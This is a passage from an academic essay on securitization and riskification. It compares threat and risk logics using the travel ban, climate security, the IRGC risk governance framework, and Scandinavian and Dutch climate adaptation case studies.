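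The wording of the travel ban supports this reading. After courts blocked the first order, Trump issued a revised version in March 2017 that covered six countries. Its stated reason was that the risk of mistakenly admitting someone who intended to commit terrorism was "unacceptably high" while officials reviewed how they screened applicants. Officials could make this claim about weak screening without pointing to any particular plot, yet the order shut out whole nationalities.

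Clapton still distinguishes threat from risk by certainty and time. A threat is a danger that people treat as definite and close at hand, while a risk is uncertain and lies in the future. Clapton's fairly narrow challenge to Corry is that officials can use either kind of story to obtain exceptional powers. If so, the entries in each row of Corry's table need not go together, because the story a speaker tells does not determine what becomes legitimate once people accept it.

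Certainty and time are also hard to use as dividing lines because both are matters of degree. An attack that intelligence officers think 90% likely next week is clearly a threat by these standards, and one they think 1% likely within twenty years is clearly a risk, but there is no natural boundary between them. Corry's own criterion, whether a speaker blames a direct cause or background conditions, does not have this problem, since a screening system can be weak whether the next attacker applies for a visa tomorrow or in 2040.

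A defender of Corry could question how exceptional the two measures were. Trump based the travel ban on a power that Congress had given presidents in 1952, and the Supreme Court upheld the third version by five votes to four in 2018. The border emergency rested on a 1976 law, under which presidents have kept dozens of emergencies in force by renewing them every year. But the border emergency is harder to present as ordinary. Congress had approved only $1.375 billion for barriers, and the declaration was meant to release $3.6 billion that Congress had set aside for military construction. When Trump announced the declaration, he said he could have built the wall without it, only more slowly. His remark suggests that the danger was not urgent, which supports Clapton's argument well.

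These two cases prove that risk and exceptional measures can go together, but not how often they do. Aradau and van Munster also drew their examples from the war on terror, where exceptional measures are likely to be unusually common. In a better test, researchers would select policies without knowing how they turned out. Suppose they selected 100, of which ministers had presented 50 mainly as answers to threats and 50 mainly as answers to risks. If 40 of the first group and 5 of the second involved exceptional measures, Corry's columns would describe a strong tendency, and the travel ban would be one of a few mixtures. If the numbers were 24 and 22, knowing how ministers present a problem would barely help us predict whether they break the rules, and calling the 22 cases "mixtures" would only explain away the evidence against Corry's columns.

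### How talk of catastrophe supports routine management

Climate policy presents the opposite puzzle, since people describe a coming catastrophe but respond with targets and reporting rules. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, Methmann and Rothe traced this pattern through debates on emissions, adaptation and security, and argued that it is not accidental.

Their method comes from the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, who held that people with different demands become a political group when they see themselves as facing the same adversary. Farmers who want water and students who want free speech have little in common until both blame the same regime. An analyst using this theory reads speeches and documents to see how they divide the world into sides and who is on each side.

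*Climate security as governmentality* (Oels 2013) summarizes the geographer Erik Swyngedouw's argument that presenting climate change as an apocalypse turns all people into "universal victims" and makes carbon dioxide the outside enemy. This hides the conflicts between people who profit from fossil fuels and people who suffer from their use. Because the enemy is a gas, there is no opponent to fight, and the response is limited to measuring it, pricing it and asking everybody to emit less. Methmann and Rothe go further and argue that these small measures need the apocalypse for their authority.

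The Security Council's statement of July 2011 partly fits this pattern. According to *Rendering climate change governable by risk* (Oels, 2013), the Council saw the loss of territory to the sea as the ultimate security threat for low-lying island states. Yet the statement expressed concern only that climate change might, in the long run, "aggravate certain existing threats" to peace, and this wording does not call for emergency action.

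Some governments have since adopted the word "emergency". An essay published by E-International Relations notes that several countries have officially declared a climate emergency, while exceptional responses remain doubtful. The British House of Commons did so in May 2019, in a motion that gave nobody any new powers. The following month the government amended an existing law to change its 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero, meaning that any remaining emissions must be balanced by removals. The routine process that led to this change was under way before the declaration, as ministers had asked the government's climate advisers to review the target in October 2018. The case therefore illustrates Methmann and Rothe's argument less well than the order of events suggests, although the declaration may have made net zero easier to pass.

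Even if one logic depended on the other, the two would remain distinct, much as judging is different from policing although courts rely on the police. The claim that routine risk management needs visions of catastrophe also looks too strong outside climate policy. Food and elevator inspectors have worked for decades without anyone invoking catastrophe.

It may be too strong within climate policy as well. Rothe later distinguished three ways of talking about the subject, which IFSH's *Apocalyptic thinking in global climate politics* summarizes. Eco-catastrophists expect a global disaster and want the United Nations to run a planetary emergency response. Eco-modernists see a gradual process that people can steer through technology. Planetary realists think the catastrophe has already arrived and want to help vulnerable communities adapt. Eco-catastrophists put the most weight on a coming disaster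 and ask for emergency management, as the 1998 theory of securitization would predict, but eco-modernists propose gradual management that doesn't depend much on a disaster.

To settle this, researchers would need to find risk programmes whose supporters rarely mention catastrophe, and follow them over time. If budgets for flood maps and emission inventories shrank whenever apocalyptic talk faded, Methmann and Rothe would be right that the programmes depend on it. If the budgets held steady, the apocalyptic language would look more like something politicians add to programmes that would exist anyway. Neither result would show that threat and risk are one logic, because researchers must distinguish the two before they can measure whether one supports the other.

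### Risk as a technique of government

The French philosopher Michel Foucault thought that modern governments do much of their work by shaping the conditions in which people make their own decisions, rather than by giving orders. For example, a tax makes cigarettes more expensive, or a league table leads parents to choose another school. Foucault called this the "conduct of conduct", and scholars who study it use the term **governmentality**. These scholars examine how officials make a problem thinkable, for example through statistics, and what practical techniques officials then use to deal with it.

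From this standpoint, risk is a family of techniques that people invented at different times for different problems, so it has no single logic. Aradau and van Munster describe one of these techniques, insurance, in nineteenth-century France. When injured workers took their employers to court, the cases raised awkward questions about exploitation. Insurance turned such accidents into a normal cost of industry, which a common fund could pay for without anyone having to decide who was to blame.

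Oels sorted the later history into three modes of risk management, which the island and its beetle can illustrate. In the traditional mode, officials calculate probabilities and reduce the risk to a tolerable level. They inspect the fifty suspect ships and accept that roughly one infested ship a year will slip past. In the second mode, which Oels takes from Michael Dillon and calls risk management through contingency, officials assume that the beetle will arrive some day but that nobody can predict when. They have farmers plant several crops, store seed and practise for a failed harvest. In the third, the precautionary mode of Aradau and van Munster, officials turn away every ship whose captain cannot prove it is free of beetles.

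Oels then followed the politics of climate change from 1988 to 2010. In the 1990s, governments mostly treated it in the traditional way. Scientists were to identify a safe concentration of greenhouse gases, and diplomats were to negotiate the cuts needed to stay below it. From 2003, people increasingly described climate change as a security issue, with a first peak in 2007, and the second mode became more common. Officials who no longer expected to prevent serious warming began to prepare for the disasters, migration and conflict that might follow.

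Oels describes a "climatization" of security, in which security professionals added climate disruption to the things they plan for. The resulting measures were routine efforts to build resilience and were not meant to slow global warming. Oels thinks researchers who spoke of a failed securitization missed this change because they expected drastic cuts in emissions. Oels also warns that the resilience measures are not necessarily gentle, since concern for the safety of vulnerable people abroad can be used to justify military intervention.

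Nicole Detraz and Michele Betsill read much of the same material differently. They studied reports and treaty documents from 1995 to 2007 and the Security Council's debate of April 2007. They found no shift, because the writers and speakers had always understood climate security mainly as the safety of people. Oels replies that some of the changes came too late for them to observe.

The newer mode joined the older one without replacing it. Oels found that traditional, science-based management remained dominant in policy on both emissions and adaptation, and it has remained so in climate diplomacy since. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments undertook to hold warming well below 2°C, which is a tolerable level in the traditional sense. Lövbrand, Oels and Steig (2026), who introduced a journal issue on governmentality and climate politics, list "overshoot" among its themes. Overshoot is a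 period in which warming exceeds a target before falling back, so people who use the word still have a target in mind.

Oels poses a different problem for Corry than the travel ban does. Clapton's cases cross the line between risk and security, whereas Oels raises the possibility that the risk side is not a coherent category. Corry's column for riskification includes both resilience, which belongs to Oels's second mode, and precaution, which gives its name to the third. Oels also places pre-emptive strikes and shoot-to-kill policies in that third mode, and these have more in common with securitization than with a seed store.

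But Oels's chapter on climate security also supports a reply. It describes four forms of power, from the sovereign's use of law and punishment to the management of unpredictable shocks, and calls them ideal types that nobody can observe in pure form. Foucault had insisted that old forms remain when new ones appear, and that the main change is in which form dominates. Researchers should therefore study how people recombine old and new techniques in particular cases. If Oels can use four forms of power in this way, Corry can do the same with three forms of politics.

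Comparing many policies could show whether Corry drew the lines in useful places. If traditional calculation and preparedness had similar political effects, both producing long programmes under ordinary law, while drastic pre-emption regularly came with suspended rights, that would suggest that Corry's distinction is sound but that pre-emption belongs under securitization. If calculation and preparedness differed from each other as much as either differs from emergency politics, risk politics would be too coarse to keep as a single category.

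### Threat and risk as two dimensions of securitization

In *The Securitisation of Climate Change* (2016), Thomas Diez, Franziskus von Lucke and Zehra Wellmann proposed a compromise. They distinguish threat from risk but treat both as dimensions of securitization, whereas Corry treats risk as a separate process. They then combine each dimension with three kinds of referent object: territorial (usually a state), individual (people and their livelihoods) and planetary (humanity or the earth as a whole). This gives six ways of talking about climate change as a security issue. The claims in the table are invented examples.

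| Referent object | Threat dimension | Risk dimension |
|---|---|---|
| **Territorial** | Refugees from a drought will overwhelm our border this summer | Droughts may make our neighbours less stable, so we should monitor their harvests |
| **Individual** | The next cyclone will kill thousands on this coast unless someone intervenes | Families in poor housing are more likely to die in heatwaves, so we should improve it |
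| **Planetary** | Civilization will collapse unless we halt emissions now | Each further rise in temperature makes irreversible changes more likely, so we should keep a margin of safety |

The table shows more clearly than Corry's comparison that people who disagree about climate security may agree entirely on how certain or urgent the danger is, and differ over whom to protect. A general who wants to keep migrants out and an aid worker who wants to house them can both speak of risk and plan decades ahead. Critics may therefore dislike securitization partly because it is usually concerned with the state, and that objection would still apply when the general speaks of risk.

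The compromise proposed by Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann requires a looser definition of securitization. Monitoring a neighbour's harvests is not an exceptional measure, and a less stable neighbour is not a threat to anyone's existence. If such a policy counts as securitized, the word loses the strict meaning that Corry wanted to protect. By giving threat and risk separate columns in their framework, however, they concede most of what Corry argued. The remaining disagreement is partly about what to call the two columns together.

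The distinction between threat and risk is more than a matter of naming, because the table's columns might turn out to be useless. Two readers who sort the same speeches independently should mostly put them in the same cells. If they cannot, the categories are too vague to be useful in research. The columns should also make a difference within each row. If governments that describe drought abroad as a threat to their territory send troops to the border, and those that describe it as a risk pay for harvest forecasts, the distinction explains something that the referent object does not. If both groups do the same things, the distinction can be dropped without losing any explanation.

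The same test works on a single speech. A minister may ask for patrol boats because migrants are about to land and for drought-resistant seed because harvests might fail in ten years. That speech is a mixture, because each request follows from its own reason and a parliament could grant one and refuse the other. If the minister could swap the two reasons and still defend both requests equally well, the distinction between threat and risk would not have affected the policy.

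## The case for risk governance, and what riskification adds to it

The scholars discussed so far mostly study how people talk about dangers and what that talk allows governments to do. Many risk scientists start instead from the dangers themselves. Morsut and Engen quote the sociologist Eugene Rosa, who wrote in 1998 that risk exists "independent of our perceptions" and of our judgments about what is at stake and how likely the harm is.

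Asbestos shows why this view appeals to people who have to prevent harm. Shipyard workers in the 1940s breathed in asbestos dust, and many died of cancer decades later, although most had never heard anyone call the dust a risk. Measuring the dust could have saved lives, whereas a study of how people in the shipyards talked about risk would have found little.

Risk scientists therefore see their task as finding risks, estimating them well and helping people manage them. An influential guide to this work is the framework of the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a non-profit organization founded in Geneva in 2003. *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the council's founders believed handling many risks takes more than management or control by a single organization. The German risk scholar Ortwin Renn led the team that wrote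 the framework, which IRGC first published in 2005. According to IRGC (2017), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff drew on it for a manual on military risk, and the European Commission used it for its guidance on regulation.

### How the IRGC framework works

The framework has four stages, and communication takes place in all of them. Suppose a factory wants to discharge a new chemical into a lake where people fish.

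In the first stage, **framing**, people decide what the problem is before anyone measures it. The water agency may think mainly about drinking water, the fishing families about food and the factory's workers about their jobs. Renn (2008) gives a similar example in *White Paper on Risk Governance*, in which consumers may worry about artificial additives in food while manufacturers worry about germs that multiply when food is stored badly at home. IRGC wants these groups involved from the start, because assessors rarely measure what the framing leaves out. IRGC argues that a wider framing of the dangers behind the 2007 financial crisis would have covered opaque financial products and political pressure to extend home ownership, as well as weak bank regulation.

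The second stage, **appraisal**, consists of two investigations. In a risk assessment, scientists estimate the possible harm. Suppose that rats show no ill effects from the chemical at daily doses of up to 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Toxicologists commonly divide such a figure by 100, to allow for differences between rats and people and between one person and another. For an adult who weighs 60 kg, this gives a limit of:

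5 mg ÷ 100 × 60 = 3 mg a day

If each kilogram of fish from the lake contained 10 mg of the chemical, a typical resident who eats 50 grams a day would take in 0.5 mg, well below the limit. But someone in a family that lives on its catch might eat 400 grams a day and take in 4 mg. The result therefore depends on whom the assessors choose to study, and on a factor of 100 that is partly a convention. Renn accepts that experts have to make such choices before they can assess anything, and does not think this discredits the results. But in Renn's view, risk managers and the public need to know what the choices were.

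The other investigation is a concern assessment, in which social scientists study what people fear or value, and why. They might learn that the families distrust the factory because of an earlier spill, or that fishing matters to them for reasons other than food.

The next step is a **judgement** about the risk. It is acceptable if nobody needs to reduce it, tolerable if the benefits justify it once people have reduced it, and intolerable if no reduction would be enough. IRGC gives nuclear power as an example of a tolerable risk. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, some countries decided to close their reactors and others kept building them, although all had access to much the same evidence. Their different decisions show how much the judgement depends on what people value.

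IRGC's example of an acceptable risk works less well. IRGC reasons that people who use internet-connected devices accept the danger of hacking in return for convenience. But in October 2016, attackers used many thousands of hacked cameras and other devices to block access to major websites. This harmed people who had never bought such a device and whom nobody had asked to accept the risk.

In the **management** stage, officials choose measures, carry them out and check whether they work. The water agency could ban the discharge, require a filter or advise the families to eat less fish. The advice would put a heavy burden on the families and none on the factory, and IRGC counts such unfair divisions of risk and benefit among the common failures of risk governance. IRGC also wants different people to handle appraisal and management, which makes it harder for an agency to find only the dangers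 it can afford to fix. In a 2012 revision, Andreas Klinke and Renn put more weight on learning, so that officials would revise earlier decisions as results came in.

IRGC illustrates why **communication** matters with the example of L'Aquila, an Italian town where a series of small tremors had alarmed residents in 2009. At a meeting, scientists told the authorities how uncertain the evidence was. The authorities then told residents to stay calm, saying the scientists had concluded that no major earthquake was imminent. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter, though higher courts later cleared the scientists. IRGC recommends two-way communication at every stage, partly so that the public learns how uncertain the experts are.

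The history of North Sea herring gives some evidence that the approach works. Regulators ignored signs that stocks were low, the fishery collapsed in 1975, and it did not reopen until 1981. When stocks fell dangerously low again in 1995, regulators considered the concerns of fishermen and the industry along with the scientific estimates, involved both groups in the decision, and quickly imposed strict quotas. By 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure. IRGC credits the recovery to the combination of scientific and concern assessment. However, regulators in 1995 also knew more about herring and acted faster, so two episodes in one fishery cannot show how much the fishermen's involvement contributed.

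### Who should decide about which risks

Renn distinguishes four kinds of risk problem and recommends wider participation for each successive kind, so under this framework not every risk needs a public debate.

| Kind of problem | Main difficulty | Example | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Causes and remedies are clear | Car accidents and seat belts | Regulators and industry experts |
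| **Complex** | Many causes interact | Failure of a large electricity grid | The same people and outside scientists |
| **Uncertain** | Nobody knows enough to estimate the harm with confidence | Gene drives | The same people and those the decision affects |
| **Ambiguous** | People disagree about what the evidence means or what matters | Genetically modified crops | The same people and the wider public |

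Regulators can use established routines for seat belts. They know how people die in car crashes and roughly how many lives a belt saves, so a long consultation would mostly cause delay. IRGC warns against "paralysis by analysis", in which so many people take part that nobody decides anything.

A large electricity grid needs more expertise because one failure can spread to water pumps, telephones and hospitals. No single company's engineers understand all of these systems, but outside scientists can help model them. Residents would suffer in a blackout, but most could add little to a model of how it spreads.

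The harm from a gene drive is much harder to predict. The technique passes a gene to far more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, and it might one day stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria. Under ideal conditions, a drive would grow from 1% of the copies of a gene in a population to more than 70% in seven generations. A release could therefore be hard to reverse, and scientists cannot yet say how it would affect other species. People have to decide how large a safety margin to keep and how much possible benefit to give up for it. Biologists have no special authority on that question, so Renn would involve the people who might catch malaria and those whose livelihoods a release might damage.

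More research may not settle every disagreement over genetically modified crops. Morsut and Engen distinguish interpretative ambiguity, where people draw different conclusions from the same evidence, from normative ambiguity, where their values differ. A better feeding trial might persuade someone who doubts that a crop is safe to eat, but not someone who objects to a few companies owning the seeds. Renn therefore recommends a debate open to the whole society.

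Participation thus widens for two reasons. Outside scientists help with a complex problem because of what they know, while the public has a claim to take part in an ambiguous one because the decision is partly about how people should live. If regulators already knew enough, they would not need the outside scientists, but the public would still have a claim to take part.

Renn also stresses that the four categories describe the state of knowledge about a hazard rather than the hazard itself. A problem can therefore change category while the physical danger stays the same.

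### Morsut and Engen's comparison

Morsut and Engen compare risk governance with riskification on three points, starting with what a risk is. They describe risk governance as realist, because its practitioners treat risks as real things to measure, and riskification as constructivist, because its scholars ask how people come to label some dangers as risks and not others.

Risk governance and riskification scholars also see the actors differently. In risk governance, the actors are managers, scientists and policymakers who look for the best way to handle a problem. Morsut and Engen call them "rational actors". Riskification scholars study "discursive actors", who shape how others understand the problem. These scholars assume that experts' training and beliefs affect what they find, and that some people are better placed than others to make their description of a risk the official one.

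The third difference is in their **tools**. Risk governance relies on procedures such as risk assessment, evaluation and communication, whereas riskification leads to resilience, preparedness and planning for possible futures. This contrast is weaker than the other two because Morsut and Engen list the precautionary principle under both, and a risk assessment often ends in a preparedness plan.

In the lake example, a risk scientist would ask whether 3 mg a day is the right limit, while a riskification scholar would ask why the agency acted on the toxicologists' figure after ignoring the families' complaints for years.

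Renn is not easily classed as a realist. The framework's founding white paper states that risks are "not real phenomena but originate in the human mind", and that actual harm connects them to reality. Renn takes no side in the dispute between realists and constructivists, and insists only that people keep claims about evidence apart from claims about values. Morsut and Engen call risk governance realist because it treats even uncertainty as something to measure. This describes the practice of many risk scientists better than Renn's theory. Risk governance and riskification differ less over what risks are than over what scholars should find out about them.

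Morsut and Engen also claim that riskification overlaps with risk governance whenever uncertainty and ambiguity are high. They think experts can handle a simple risk in a largely neutral way. When the evidence is insufficient, people have to argue about who is in danger, which facts count and what kind of problem they face. In doing so, they construct the risk, much as riskification scholars describe. The resulting laws, guidelines and arrangements for cooperation also resemble the permanent programmes that Corry expects.

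This is plausible for gene drives, but it underestimates how much people also constructed the risks that now look simple. British drivers did not have to wear seat belts until 1983. Several earlier bills had failed, and opponents argued that adults should be free to take the risk. Supporters had to persuade Parliament that road deaths were a matter for governments rather than for careless drivers. This was also riskification, and the risk looks simple today partly because they succeeded in persuading Parliament.

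The two approaches differ in how they treat power. Risk governance prescribes procedures, and Morsut and Engen think it tries to keep them from turning into power struggles. Riskification scholars examine those struggles and ask who gained the authority to define the risk. Morsut and Engen warn that even a relationship of trust between experts and the public can involve unequal power and conflicts of interest. But riskification scholars offer no procedures to replace the ones they criticize, so an official who has to decide next month whether to permit a field trial will get more help from IRGC.

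### Can a risk be both real and constructed?

A risk can be both real and constructed if the two words apply to different parts of it. The chemical in the lake will have the same effect on a person's liver whatever the council calls the problem. But people set the limit of 3 mg. If toxicologists had divided by 50 instead of 100, the limit would be 6 mg and the fishing families would be within it, although their livers would be in exactly the same condition.

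Probability is harder to classify because it depends on both the world and what an assessor knows about it. Two assessors with different evidence may reasonably give different probabilities for the same spill. Solberg and Njå (2012) therefore deny, in *Reflections on the ontological status of risk*, that risk is a self-explanatory concept that exists by its own virtue. Aven and Renn point out in *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain* that the usual social science definitions treat risk as independent of anyone's knowledge or perceptions, which is close to Rosa's position.

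*A framework for understanding risk* (Ylönen and Aven, 2023) reduces the confusion by separating ontology (what exists) from epistemology (how people can know about it). A person can then hold that the causes of harm exist independently of us and that every estimate of the harm reflects someone's methods and assumptions.

Stronger versions of the two views do conflict. Rosa's claim covers likelihood as well as harm, so a constructivist who thinks every probability depends partly on what the assessor knows has to reject it. A realist has to reject the idea that nothing outside human discussion could show an estimate to be wrong, which is hard to defend. If an insurer expects 100 of its 1,000 drivers to make a claim and 300 do, its estimate was badly wrong, no matter how many experts agreed with it.

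But such checks need frequent events. Renn notes that validating an estimate is fairly simple for car accidents and much harder where harm is rare or its causes are unclear. A mistaken estimate of a rare harm may guide policy for decades before anyone can show it is wrong, and until then its influence depends largely on the standing of the people who made it. This gives Morsut and Engen's claim a better basis, because although people construct every risk to some extent, the power to define one matters most where errors are slow to come to light.

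### Does deliberation remove hidden power?

Defenders of risk governance can reply that the framework already deals with power by bringing more people into the decision. IRGC lists several ways powerful people spoil the process, including the exclusion of some groups, experts' hidden agendas, and officials who assume that "authority knows best".

However, somebody has to decide which of the four kinds of problem a risk is, and that decision determines who takes part. If the water agency classes the lake as a complex problem, it will invite more toxicologists. If it classes the lake as ambiguous, it will have to invite the fishing families and the public. An agency that would rather not hear from the families can keep them out, without openly excluding them, by calling the problem complex.

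IRGC could answer that the families should have taken part in framing, before anyone classified the problem, but someone would still have had to choose who took part. No procedure can completely avoid that choice, though some procedures are better than others. If the agency must publish its reasons for calling the lake complex, and the families can challenge them before an independent body, its power is at least visible and open to correction.

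People may also be invited to discuss the wrong question. In the French dispute over genetically modified crops that Chaia Heller studied, many of the small farmers who opposed the crops objected to treating the issue mainly as one of scientific risk. They wanted to discuss what kind of farming France should have and whose knowledge should count. A forum on how much risk to tolerate would have included these farmers without addressing their main point.

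European legislators eventually dealt with part of this objection in another way. A 2015 directive let each member state restrict or ban the cultivation of crops that the EU had authorized. A government could cite reasons such as land use or the effect on rural economies, without disputing the official safety assessment. More than half of the member states used this power within the year. They agreed to differ, rather than reaching the mutual understanding that Renn hopes public debate will produce. This moved part of the question from risk governance into normal politics.

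People can also gain power by acting outside the official process. IRGC describes how companies that wanted to test hydraulic fracturing for gas in Germany underestimated the importance of involving local communities. Residents mobilized against the pilot projects, and the companies cancelled them. IRGC concludes that companies should consult earlier. A riskification scholar might add that the residents had influence because they could stop the projects, and that replacing protest with consultation could have left them with less influence.

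The same question about power applies to IRGC. Morgan and colleagues report that its supporters before 2012 included the insurer Swiss Re and the electricity companies EDF and E.ON, along with several governments. These companies had a large interest in how governments judge risks, including those of nuclear power. Their support does not show that they influenced the framework, and IRGC later got most of its money from a Swiss university. But someone who studied only the procedures would miss that these companies supported a body that helped to define good risk governance.

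Nobody has published a revised version of the framework since 2023, and the newest version IRGC offers is still the 2017 summary. IRGC has closed. Morgan and colleagues, who include Renn and other former leaders, write that it had trouble raising money in its later years and that former participants held a final workshop in October 2024. They think the world still needs a neutral body to bring people together over risks. Even IRGC's neutrality had limits. Its board was so uncomfortable about a 2010 report on solar geoengineering that it published the report under its authors' names instead of as an official product.

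*Conceptual framework to study the politics of climate risk management* (Karlson, 2025) develops Morsut and Engen's comparison most directly. Karlson argues that writers on risk governance do not critically examine the politics of the practices they recommend. To study those politics, Karlson keeps Morsut and Engen's three categories (how people talk about risk, who acts, and which tools they use) and adds a fourth, the effects of treating something as a risk. One possible effect is depoliticization, because expert estimates look objective and outsiders find them hard to challenge.

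The new category is an improvement because a researcher using only the other three could describe a consultation in detail without finding out whether it made any difference. At the lake, the researcher would now also have to find out whether the factory installed a filter, whether the families still ate the fish, and whether they could still object. Karlson does not claim that this is guidance for governments, and doubts that either approach offers adequate advice on climate change. Risk governance scholars tend to recommend more or different risk management, but Karlson cites case studies in which officials faced with a new danger mostly reinforced the procedures they already had.

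## Does treating climate adaptation as a risk take the politics out of it?

Critics of risk politics raise depoliticization more often than any of the other effects that Karlson wants researchers to look for. They fear that once officials treat a problem as a risk, they will settle choices about values through technical procedure instead of public dispute. Researchers have studied this most closely in climate adaptation, which means adjusting to the effects of climate change rather than cutting the emissions that cause it. Adaptation involves many choices about values. For example, a town that expects more floods has to decide which streets to protect, whether to still allow building by the water, and who should pay.

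Much of the evidence comes from RISKSEC 2.0, a project in which Norwegian, Swedish and Dutch researchers studied adaptation from October 2020 to March 2025. The Research Council of Norway contributed 12 million kroner (a little over €1 million), according to the University of Stavanger's *Climate change adaptation strategies*. The advisory board included Ortwin Renn, who led the work on the IRGC framework, and Thomas Diez, who treats risk as a dimension of securitization.

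### How the researchers looked for risk politics

The researchers used the same three categories as Morsut and Engen: actors, tools and discourse. They counted military officials, defence budgets and talk of survival as signs of threat logic, and risk analysts, flood maps and talk of probabilities as signs of risk logic. They classed adaptation as normal politics if officials handled it much as they would handle education.

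Corry's table treats normal politics, riskification and securitization as three separate kinds of politics. Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Variations of riskification*, place them on a single scale, much as Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann had proposed, with normal politics at one end, securitization through threats at the other, and degrees of riskification between them. A scale suits messy cases, but it also makes it easy to find a little riskification. A town that buys one flood map has moved slightly away from normal politics on this scale, even if its councillors still decide about flood protection exactly as they decide about schools.

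### National policy in three countries

In January 2005, the storm Gudrun blew down about 75 million cubic metres of trees in southern Sweden and cut off power to hundreds of thousands of homes. That summer the government appointed a commission to study how vulnerable the country was to climate change. In *Threatification, riskification, or normal politics?*, Englund and Barquet (2023) reviewed Swedish adaptation policy from 2005 to 2022 and found that extreme weather in 2005 started to turn adaptation from a non-political issue into one that people discussed as a risk. In its 2018 national adaptation strategy, the government presented climate change as a risk that adaptation can control.

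In Sweden, the language of climate adaptation has changed more than the practice. Officials rely on research, advice from expert agencies and climate risk assessments, and the usual public bodies remain in charge. Englund and Barquet conclude that adaptation has mostly become part of business-as-usual politics.

For *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens*, Mees and Surian (2023) analysed 19 national policy documents and interviewed seven policymakers and experts. They found that Dutch officials mostly present climate change as a set of manageable risks. The 2021 edition of the Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, mentions an "existential task", but such language is rare. Mees and Surian call the result a mild form of riskification, which shows in how officials talk about water and in the tools they use. The range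 of actors involved fits normal politics better than riskification, because the government asks every level of administration, businesses and citizens to share the work.

Heat and drought showed no clear signs of riskification. The size of the danger does not explain this difference. Floods have killed almost nobody in the Netherlands since the disaster of 1953, whereas heat killed an estimated 1,400 to 2,200 people there in the summer of 2003 alone.

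Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, compared these two countries with Norway. They found signs of risk-oriented policy that officials nevertheless presented as "business as usual". To explain why securitization takes hold in some places and stalls in others, they point to three features that a policy field already has:

- **Government organization.** Where several ministries and levels of government share responsibility, no single idea or group can easily take over the whole field. Norway has guidelines for particular hazards but no law on adaptation as such, so its municipalities have a lot of freedom to decide what the word means.
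- **Established ideas.** People judge new dangers partly by what they remember of old ones. A country that has fought the sea for centuries will readily accept another programme against flooding, but may not think of a hot week in July as a disaster.
- **Actor networks.** People who already work in a field have interests in how others describe it. Dutch water engineers have their own agencies and budgets, and nobody has comparable resources for dealing with heat.

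These factors plausibly explain what happened, but the explanation would be hard to disprove. Memories of floods could explain either why the Dutch treat flooding as a grave national danger or why they treat it as routine work for engineers. To test the explanation, researchers would have to say in advance which result they expect from a given history. Barquet and colleagues also struggled to separate the factors when they applied them to cities, partly because an organization's culture is hard to distinguish from its structure.

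### Four cities, four versions

Barquet and colleagues studied Dordrecht in the Netherlands, Halmstad in Sweden, and Stavanger and Bergen in Norway, all of which face floods, heavy rain or storm surges. They analysed 65 documents, 40 of them from Dordrecht and the regional bodies around it, and conducted 38 interviews. In November 2023 they discussed the results at a workshop in Stockholm with 11 people from local and regional government and the insurance industry.

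| City | Approach to adaptation | Main source of expertise | What shaped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dordrecht** | Adapt in steps, alongside other building work | Regional authorities and consultants | A long history of living with floods |
| **Halmstad** | Forecast the climate, then plan for the forecast | Consultants and national agencies | Existing procedures for managing risk |
| **Stavanger** | Prepare for climate risks as for any other emergency | Its own staff and consultants | The oil and gas industry |
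| **Bergen** | Manage water through city planning | Its own staff, some of them former climate researchers | A fatal landslide and a flood in 2005 |

Halmstad's officials were the most confident. A 2021 municipal report states that "risks can be built away". This is reasonable for some dangers, since a house on higher ground floods less often. The municipality lists what is at risk, estimates probabilities and damage, ranks the results and proposes measures. But its calculations use only two scenarios for future emissions. If the sea rises further than it does in either scenario, a district that looked safe on the map will flood.

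In Dordrecht, which lies on an island between rivers, people told the researchers "we just do what we can". Officials there have moved away from relying on dikes alone. They also plan for emergencies, and they adapt streets only when they need rebuilding, because this costs less. A municipal team advises developers and other departments on adaptation but cannot make any department follow its advice.

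Barquet and colleagues attribute much of Stavanger's approach to its risk culture, meaning an organization's shared habits in dealing with risk. Oil companies work hard to reduce the risk of an accident to an acceptable level, but don't expect to eliminate it. The city's preparedness department treats floods the same way. It took charge of adaptation in 2007, after arguing that adaptation would otherwise become an afterthought to cutting emissions.

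Risk memory, or what a community retains from past disasters, mattered more in Bergen. After a landslide at Hatlestad killed three people in 2005, officials pressed for action and worked with a national agency to map slopes that might give way. Their maps became the basis for national guidelines. Barquet and colleagues suspect that such memories can also hold a city back, because people who have lived through a disaster may trust a concrete wall more than a restored wetland. They acknowledge that few studies have examined this directly.

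### What the city study measured and what it inferred

Barquet and colleagues conclude that the four versions of riskification "equally depoliticize" climate risk. Some of their evidence is direct. In Halmstad, people who work on adaptation said that elected representatives took little interest in it and officials had to keep the work going themselves. Halmstad also depends on consultants for its risk maps, and software licences can limit how far the municipality may change or update them. Stavanger has its own experts, but it once had to ask a research institute to check an analysis of its future climate because its staff could not assess the models. Councillors would probably have found the analysis even harder to question.

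Barquet and colleagues found that the assessments concentrate on hazards and buildings and pay little attention to poor health, disability or segregation. Suppose two streets would both flood to a depth of half a metre. Most residents of one own a car and have insurance, while many in the other are elderly tenants who cannot manage stairs. A flood map shows both streets in the same colour, although the council may have good reason to protect the tenants first. If nobody raises that choice with the council, it in effect makes the choice by relying on the map.

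These findings are weaker evidence of depoliticization. The researchers sorted their material under thirteen headings, such as how urgent the language was, who was responsible and which tools people used. None covered whether anyone had disputed a decision, or whether a dispute had moved from councillors to officials. The interviews were with officials, experts, consultants and people from an insurer and a housing company, so residents who might have felt excluded had little chance to say so. Barquet and colleagues also suggest that the focus on protection may make the public complacent, but they did not survey the public.

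Comparing the four cities cannot show whether risk methods caused the lack of debate. All four used risk methods, and Barquet and colleagues judged all four to be depoliticized, so there is no city without risk methods, or with lively politics, to compare them with. The lack of debate may have another cause, since storm drains attract little public interest in most places, however officials describe them.

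The charge of depoliticization also assumes that the issue was political to begin with. In Sweden, adaptation was not a political issue until people began to describe it as a risk, so riskification seems to have made it political at the national level. In the Netherlands, Mees and Surian argue that flood protection had become depoliticized before climate change was on the agenda. Heat and drought fit the critics' argument even less well. Dutch officials have hardly riskified them, and this has led to less attention and less money rather than a livelier debate.

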